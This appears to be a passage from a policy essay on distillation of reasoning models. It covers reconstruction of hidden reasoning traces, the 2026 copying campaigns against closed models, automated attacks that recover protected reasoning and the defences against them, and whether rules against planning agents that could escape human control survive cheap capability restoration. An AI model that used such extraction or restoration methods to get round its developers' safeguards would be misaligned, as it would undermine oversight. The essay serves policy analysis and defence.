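| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 13.0 | 68.4 | 6.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 16.4 | 19.8 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
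| The small open model's own traces | 48.8 | 63.2 | 11.3 | 19.7 |
| Reconstructed reasoning, helper trained on the small open model | 48.3 | 73.2 | 16.8 | 31.6 |
| R1's own traces | 59.6 | 72.2 | 23.8 | 43.7 |
| Reconstructed reasoning, helper trained on R1 | 52.4 | 76.0 | 19.9 | 43.7 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise two comparisons. Llama scored 52.4% on MATH-500 after training on reconstructed reasoning, against 16.4% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench after training on reconstructed reasoning, against 19.7% after training on the small open model's own traces. But both models had scored higher than 16.4% and 19.7% before any training. Compared with the untrained models, reconstructed reasoning added 10.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen.

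Training on the visible output alone lowered every score in the table. The worst case was Qwen's score on JEEBench, which fell from 28.3% to 1.6%. The student more likely stopped working through problems in writing, or stopped giving its answers in the form the test expected, than forgot nearly all its science in three passes over 10,000 examples. Either way, hiding the traces made the simplest kind of copying fail here.

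R1's traces, which anyone can obtain, matched or beat the best reconstructed reasoning in three of the four columns. R1 was about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini, scoring 91.6% on MATH-500 against 91.4%, so a copier who had R1 gained little from the closed model. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to be most useful when the closed model is far ahead of any open model the copier can use. Their closest test of this used the helper trained on the small open model, which scored 32.6% on JEEBench against GPT-5.4 mini's 85.1%. With that helper, the gains over the original students were 0.2 to 6.2 points.

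#### How much of the benefit survives hiding

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used R1 as the teacher and pretended that its traces were hidden, which let them compare the reconstructed reasoning with R1's actual traces. The helper had again learned only from the small open model.

| | Original student (%) | Reconstructed from answers only (%) | Reconstructed from answers and summaries (%) | R1's real traces (%) |
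|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH-500 | 42.1 | 44.8 | 50.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen, JEEBench | 28.3 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| Llama, JEEBench | 16.6 | 16.3 | 24.2 | 23.8 |

When the helper could use summaries, the students got about half the benefit of the real traces in the first two rows and all of it in the third. When it had only answers, they got less than a sixth. Qwen's MATH-500 scores aren't useful for this comparison because even the real traces raised them by only one point. For a copier without a strong open model, most of the benefit came from the summaries, so a company that stopped showing them would make this kind of copying much less effective. Copiers with a strong open model would lose less. When the helper had learned from R1 and the teacher was GPT-5.4 mini, removing the summaries lowered the students' scores by two to five points.

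Reconstruction is also cheap. Zhang and colleagues paid about $173 for 10,000 answers from GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose from 67.0% with 5,000 questions to 80.8% with 15,000, though its gains on JEEBench were tapering off by then.

Neither student model improved at programming. On LiveCodeBench, a test of writing code, Qwen's best score after training on GPT-5.4 mini's reconstructed reasoning was 28.9%, the same as before training, and Llama's score fell from 13.1% to about 10%. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the mathematical style of the reconstructed text and what the coding test required. Of their tests, programming is the closest to the skills in OpenAI's study, so the two experiments don't contradict each other.

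#### Would reconstructed reasoning teach planning?

For R1, the invented traces were about 81% as long as the real ones and shared only about half of the words. Zhang and colleagues argue that this mismatch doesn't matter if the students improve. That fits Li, Cao and colleagues' finding that students learned well from traces with many wrong digits.

Planning could be different, because reconstruction might pass on a planner's solutions better than its way of searching. The helper model knows the answer before it starts writing, so its reasoning tends to go straight to the solution without dead ends. Zhang and colleagues think this sometimes made it a better teacher than R1 itself, whose traces wander. But the students that Opedal and colleagues trained did worse when they learned from searches with few dead ends, and the same may hold for planning. Nobody seems to have tried reconstruction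 on planning puzzles, and disguised Blocksworld would be a good place to start.

### The copying campaigns of 2026

Companies that want to train on a closed model's output need a lot of it, and the terms of use usually forbid such training. OpenAI calls this unauthorised copying adversarial distillation. Anthropic made the first large disclosure of the year in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It said it had linked each campaign to a company with high confidence, using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms.

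According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in September that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, and that it had recovered full reasoning traces. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort in July to obtain protected reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI attributed a core group of the accounts involved to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure whether a single actor was behind the whole effort.

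The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI had made the broadest accusation on 8 September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), they named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's February post. They also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying.

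| Source | Accused | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, September, via Tom's Hardware | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days, through 5,380 accounts |
| OpenAI, September | People linked to Moonshot, perhaps among others | 16,000 requests in two days, from over 4,000 users |
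| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | Six companies | Billions of tokens since late 2024 |

Hidden reasoning was only one of the targets. MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, and it was after programming and tool use, which appear in the visible output. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, to use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Hiding the reasoning completely wouldn't prevent this, because a grader only has to output a grade. A closed model could therefore help train a planner by judging its plans.

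At least one US company has done this too. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

### How much do rival models owe to copying?

The US agencies say that distillation is "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the copied data. In *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, Shepard (2026) reports that Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesperson, rejected the accusations as a "deliberate attack" on China's progress in AI. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot denied in July that distillation had produced its Kimi K3 model, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman thought it "too early" to judge.

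Public evidence that copying took place is much better than evidence of how much it contributed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's disclosures, which by October attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese developers, don't measure how much China's AI sector depends on the practice.

The dates also cast doubt on some of the claims. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, and the burst of 16,000 requests to OpenAI came on 24 and 25 July. The burst can't have helped train the released version, though OpenAI had seen a low volume of similar requests from 1 July. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's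 models, or they may have listed GPT-5 by mistake, but in either case the list can't show that the original R1 depended on GPT-5.

Researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and two other organisations looked for signs of copying by giving open models the first few words of closed models' reasoning traces and comparing how the open models continued. Kimi K3's continuations were strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some prompts. A DeepSeek model and one from the American company Thinking Machines showed no such similarity to Claude. This makes it less likely that all reasoning models simply sound alike, but the researchers say their work "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*.

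If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted yielded 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion. That is nearly four times as much text as DeepSeek used to train its six students, but only about a thousandth of what it used to pretrain its base model. Copying on this scale can't replace pretraining, but it could account for much of a model's skill at reasoning, programming and using tools, which developers add late in training and with far less data.

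The think tank CNAS (2026) treats distillation as one of three ways for Chinese developers to keep up, alongside obtaining more computing power and industrial espionage. That seems more defensible than calling it "the core", because the Chinese companies also had to build and pretrain models that were good enough to learn from what they copied. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that imitating ChatGPT did little for weak base models, and nobody has published evidence that this has changed.

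### Have the new defences worked?

OpenAI tested its defences with automated attackers that adapted to the system's responses as they tried to recover protected reasoning. When the attackers went after reasoning from an earlier request, their average success rate was 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI first protected it. On GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, it was only 0.2%. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. According to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the results combine six attacking models.

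As a rough illustration, suppose the rates applied to every request in a real campaign. Collecting 1,000 traces, the number Muennighoff and colleagues trained on, would have taken about 1,900 requests at the old rate of 54.0%. It would take about 110,000 at 0.9% and 500,000 at 0.2%. The last figure is more than the 300,000 requests Anthropic reported for Moonshot in ten days, and a campaign of that size would be easier to notice.

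However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the attackers in them may be less inventive than a well-funded company. The researchers who recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in July couldn't repeat their attacks after the companies made changes, which gives OpenAI's results some independent support.

The tests measure only whether someone can obtain the real traces. They don't cover reconstructed reasoning, which requires only ordinary answers and summaries. To stop that, a company has to detect the copiers, which companies do largely by looking for unusual volume and repetition. Anthropic describes tens of thousands of similar prompts arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the agencies' advisory, including round-the-clock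 use and new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately. These methods suit campaigns with millions of requests. The 10,000 requests that Zhang and colleagues made would be much harder to detect, and a group restoring planning in one small model might need no more than that.

#### Reported delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The best evidence that defences have slowed anyone is a Reuters report of 26 November 2026, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Citing anonymous people familiar with the companies' plans, it says that measures by OpenAI and Anthropic to prevent distillation have slowed Chinese AI development. Z.AI had intended to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so, and one source said this was partly because safeguards against distillation were increasingly effective.

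The report gives a second cause, a US chip rule that took effect on 19 November. The source said the rule could push Z.AI's launch into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, but only if it loses access to computing power abroad, so its forecast is weak evidence about copying. Z.AI did not immediately comment. That same week, it also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it claims matches models three or four times its size.

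If the account is right, it is evidence that safeguards can slow copying. It also supports the claim that some Chinese models owe a good deal to American ones, because safeguards could delay Z.AI only if copying had been useful to it. But the account comes from one unnamed person, and a company that has missed a deadline has reasons to blame an outside cause. The case also concerns a months-long delay to a model with about three trillion parameters. Teaching a small open model to plan is a very different task, and strong open teachers such as Kimi K3 are already available for it.

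### What the defences cost other users

Most of these measures affect customers who aren't trying to copy anything, and who pay for hidden tokens they can't read. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the developer O'Shei (2026) argues that reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, so a customer who can't see it may let a bad process run for longer. With GPT-6.2, the system also discards hidden reasoning if anyone edits an earlier message in the conversation. This blocks one kind of attack, but a developer who trims or corrects a long conversation loses the model's earlier reasoning.

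Stricter account checks mainly affect newcomers. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudulent users exploited those routes most often. Students and independent researchers also get access through them.

The advice from NSA, CISA and FBI could do more damage. The agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected copiers, and their advisory also suggests limiting the depth of reasoning in those responses and moving suspects to weaker models without telling them. Users wrongly suspected of copying would then find it hard to notice or appeal. A legitimate business that runs automated requests all night looks a lot like a copier, and it might pay for a strong model, receive worse answers and never learn why. Researchers who test models for safety also send large numbers of similar prompts, and could publish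 results for a model they didn't know they were using.

Some of this loss of usefulness may be unavoidable. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam et al., 2026) treats copying as a contest between the teacher's owner and the student. The owner suppresses the outputs most useful to the student while keeping the model useful to customers, and the student trains on the most valuable examples still available. The paper finds that students that adapt in this way recover more than tests with less adaptive students suggest. The outputs that make a model useful also make it easier to imitate, so a company that wants to stop a determined copier has to make its product worse.

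Hiding reasoning also makes it harder for outsiders to study how a model plans. Chen and colleagues, for example, could study look-ahead in four-in-a-row only in models whose full traces were available. The company that runs a closed model can still read its traces, but regulators, customers and independent researchers would need the company to give them access before they could check whether the model searches for plans in text.

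## What would a rule against planning have to control?

Restoring planning in a restricted model requires capable base weights, text from a model that plans, computing power and a working method. A rule against planning would have to control at least one of these, and it could control only those that somebody can still withhold. Several rules in the United States and the European Union already apply to these inputs, though none targets planning itself.

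### Weights on other people's computers

People have already downloaded the base models used in most of the experiments, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A hosting site could take the files down, but those copies would remain. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) notes that "open model weights cannot be unreleased".

Governments have more power over a model that runs only on its owner's servers than over Llama, which a government order could not have recalled. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Fable and Mythos, two of its strongest models, to comply with a US Commerce Department directive. It restored access on 1 July, after the department lifted the restrictions, according to the Atlantic Council.

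The US has loosened its export rules on model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export classification for certain AI model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and on 19 November 2026 it formally removed most of it, including the classification for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Even if the rule had stayed in force, an export licence requirement couldn't have contained weights that anyone can already download.

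The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the European Commission says include loss of control over the model. This is probably the nearest thing in current law to a rule on planning, since Cohen and his co-authors also worry about loss of control. A provider could partly meet this duty by checking, before release, how easily others could restore planning, but it can do little about copies of the model after release.

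### A 26-minute run and the EU's thresholds

Regulators often use computing power to decide which models to supervise, because developers can measure it before they know what a model will be able to do. The s1 run by Muennighoff and colleagues used 16 H100 processors for 26 minutes. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the run took no more than

16 × 26 × 60 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

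The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which is 400,000 times as many.

A separate test applies to anyone who modifies another company's model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), they become the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Regulators judge this case by case but generally presume a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

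To apply this test to s1, we need the compute that went into its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. If Alibaba used about as much text as DeepSeek used for its base model, 14.8 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The first three rows of the next table use that estimate. The last row compares all the work that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1 with the 2.8 million GPU-hours implied by DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million training cost.

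| Further training | GPU-hours | Operations, at most | Share of the base model's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, on 1,000 selected examples | 7 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0009% |
| The same model, on all 59,000 examples | 394 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.05% |
| The same model, on 800,000 examples (estimated) | 5,400 | 1.9 × 10²² | 0.7% |
| Everything that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1 | 147,000 | 5.3 × 10²³ | 5% |
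| Level at which the Commission presumes a new model | | | 33% |

Someone would have to repeat the s1 run about 38,000 times to reach a third of the compute used to train its base model, Qwen. The run would still be far below the limit if my estimate for Qwen were several times too high. Even a company that downloaded DeepSeek's base model and did everything DeepSeek did to produce R1 would stay well below the limit.

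According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a modifier who doesn't know and can't estimate the original model's compute uses a limit of one third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for others. The lower limit is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, so the 800,000-example run would probably fall below it too.

The phrase "significant change" gives regulators some discretion. The s1 run arguably changed its model's capabilities significantly, even though it used little computing. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they use more than a third of the original compute. The Commission set the threshold high to keep most fine-tuning free of these duties.

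The test also applies only to those other than the original provider. Any further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's life cycle, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A company that suppressed planning, released the model and later restored it would keep its existing duties but wouldn't have created a new model.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because a limit low enough to cover the s1 run would also cover anyone who used a single H100 for seven hours. Pretraining is much easier to supervise, because it takes about 110,000 times as much computing and few organisations can afford it. By the estimate above, Qwen2.5-32B passed the 10²³ operations at which the Commission treats a model as general-purpose, but not the 10²⁵ that would bring the duty to assess loss of control. So the stricter duties probably wouldn't have applied to the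 base model in the cheapest known restoration-like run either.

### Renting chips abroad

The Commerce Department's newest rule on computing power is also based on the amount of computing. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will give certain foreign companies remote access to a large amount of computing. The rule applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of 22 countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits on chip exports.

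The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that at about 750 H100s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the bureau counts linked data centres together, and the rule still applies if a data centre starts serving such a company after the chips arrive. Suppliers also need a licence if someone uses the computing to train models for these companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

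The s1 run used about 2% of the permitted number of chips. With all 750, it would have taken about half a minute, and the 800,000-example run about seven hours. Pretraining a model like Qwen2.5-32B would take around six weeks at full speed, and perhaps a few months in practice. A Chinese company could therefore train both the base model and the student within the limit, if the base model were no larger than that. The rule matters much more for a flagship model with trillions of parameters. The limit on remote access doesn't apply to American companies or most European ones, but another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. That part can affect European companies, because its main exemption is for recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster.

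Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made a similar distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects barriers to distillation to affect later stages of training, and therefore the updates companies release between flagships. Limits on remote computing would mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind the flagships.

### Is it illegal to copy a model's outputs?

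The outputs of closed models are easier to withhold than weights, because the owner can ban an account or change what users see. But customers keep the answers they have already received. Some developers buy logs of other people's conversations with these models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), and the users in those logs had legitimate accounts. Anyone can also generate as many traces as they want from open reasoning models, and DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows distillation.

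Aishwarya Tiwari considers four areas of law in a November 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal and argues that distillation is "not obviously illegal" in the United States.

Copyright gives the owner little help. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. A model's answers therefore have no copyright to infringe. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), another court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not.

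Trade secret law normally protects only information that its owner keeps secret, and a company sends its model's answers to any customer who asks. *Compulife v. Newman* suggests that the answers might still be protected against bulk collection. The defendants hired a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret, and that using a bot to collect more quotes than any person could was improper. Tiwari doubts that the case settles the question for AI models, because a paying customer has express permission to send requests, and the Compulife defendants had also copied part of the company's code.

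Contract law is the most direct remedy, since the major providers' terms forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. But the terms bind only the customer who accepted them, so a developer who buys the outputs from a broker may have broken no contract. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits unauthorised access, but a customer with a valid subscription has authorisation.

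Fedasiuk is more optimistic about existing law because he is thinking of copiers that hide who they are. He argues that a company that invents identities and builds software to avoid detection is committing fraud, which hacking and wire fraud laws already cover. He also thinks trade secret law fits better than copyright, since the secret is the model's behaviour across millions of conversations. Both accounts can be right, since the large campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2026 involved fake accounts, but a copier that needed only 1,000 traces could buy them under its own name.

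### Washington's measures against distillation

On 23 April 2026, the White House released a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on distillation. The Next Web reports that it commits the government to sharing intelligence about foreign campaigns with US AI companies and to exploring ways to hold those responsible to account. In a brief mention of restrictions, Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to ASIS International. Strictly speaking, the copier trains a different model, which might never have had the protections.

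A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would require the government to assess copying campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). A second bill, the BLADE Act, from August, is also aimed at foreign actors. Tiwari notes that both were still in committee in November and that neither would apply to one American company copying another.

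On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". By late November, the Commerce Department had put no company on its Entity List for distillation. The list names foreign companies that need a licence to receive US goods and technology, and the department usually refuses to grant one. The department's only additions after the threat were seven companies on 23 November, including Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex. Its previous additions were in October 2025, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* links the November listings to an investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted any.

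Lists of companies also have a more general weakness, which is that a listed company can buy through a subsidiary. The Atlantic Council cites reports that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although a Pentagon list names all three parents as having likely ties to China's military. The sales were legal because the restrictions didn't cover subsidiaries. Spyware companies have long done something similar, setting up in a new country when an old one tightens its controls. The Atlantic Council recommends that governments require ownership checks on every reseller and customer in the chain. This might work for companies that buy millions of answers, but is unlikely to work for a small group that needs a few thousand.

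### Methods that everyone can read

Published methods are the hardest input to control. Muennighoff and colleagues released their model, data and code, and other researchers, including Ward and colleagues, have reused the 1,000 traces. None of the measures above restricts such release or reuse, and US export controls generally don't cover published research. Governments or companies could keep future methods secret, but the existing ones are enough to restore a good deal of ability, and the researchers who published them can't withdraw them.

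### Could the ban by Cohen and his co-authors survive cheap restoration?

Suppose a regulator adopts the 2024 proposal, forbids unlicensed training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and exempts models that only imitate people. A company trains an imitator with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and publishes the weights. Another developer then trains it on a strong planner's reasoning traces and adds reinforcement learning on long tasks. These two steps together use 10²² operations.

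If the result is a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent, the second developer has broken the ban. But the regulator would have no easy way to know, because the training run was a thousandth of the size that needs permission, it used ordinary rented hardware, and the original company did nothing wrong. The regulator would probably find out only if the developer published the model or sold access to it, or if the agent did some harm.

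The proposal has a good defense against this objection. It targets agents that could escape human control, and none of the restored or distilled models in the published experiments comes close to that. The results of further training also seem to depend heavily on the quality of the base model. If the regulator sets the limit low enough that even the best available further training could not make a permitted model dangerous, it doesn't matter much what people do after release.

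But that limit would have to fall over time. Small distilled models improved quickly between 2025 and 2026, at least in mathematics. If planning follows the same course, better teacher models and methods could make a base model that was safe to release one year dangerous the next. Cohen hoped regulators could loosen the rule as the science of safety improved, but better distillation would push them to tighten it.

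A regulator could instead classify models by what others could turn them into. Before release, the developer would have to try to restore planning with a fixed budget, then test the resulting model on disguised tasks and long plans. Even a distillation run as large as DeepSeek's would cost little compared with pretraining. An imitator that became a strong planner in this test would lose its exemption. This would close the gap that Cohen acknowledged when he said retraining might unlock hidden abilities. But most capable open-weight models might fail, and the rule would then amount to a licensing system for open release. The regulator would also have to allow a margin for future teacher models, because it couldn't recall a model after release.

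Rules for people who modify models could fill part of the remaining gap. The EU could, for example, attach duties to anyone who offers a modified model that passes certain planning tests, regardless of how much computing power they used. Regulators could find the companies that sell such models because they advertise what the models can do. The rule would do much less about people who keep their models private, and they may be the ones regulators most want to stop.

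### Is a delay worth having?

Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation is technically unenforceable, because anyone who can read a model's output can turn it into training data. He says even a successful ban would protect two or three leading companies and harm every other developer, since all AI laboratories use distillation, including on their own models. He wants the government to punish fraud without restricting distillation itself. He also wants an independent body, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to verify accusations of copying, since the evidence so far has come from the companies making them.

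But many rules work without stopping every violation. A large company has customers, assets and staff to lose, so a ban might change its behaviour even if a determined individual could ignore it. The Business Times reported that safeguards against distillation have already slowed Z.AI and Moonshot, and Tom's Hardware expects the US agencies' recommendations to make copying harder and more expensive, but not to end it. Fedasiuk doesn't really dispute this, since he thinks stopping the copying campaigns would slow Chinese progress without halting it.

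The disagreement is mostly about how useful the delay would be. If the best closed planner is far ahead of every open model, a year's delay in copying it gives researchers a year to study it and governments time to prepare for others having the same ability. If open models are close behind, the delay achieves little, because a copier can use them instead. A rule may barely delay anyone restoring ordinary planning in a small model, because R1's weights and many sets of traces are already public.

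A control may also cause a shorter delay if Washington uses it again. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term as Chinese developers lose access to overseas chips. But he thinks the shift to domestic hardware could make them less vulnerable to such restrictions over time.
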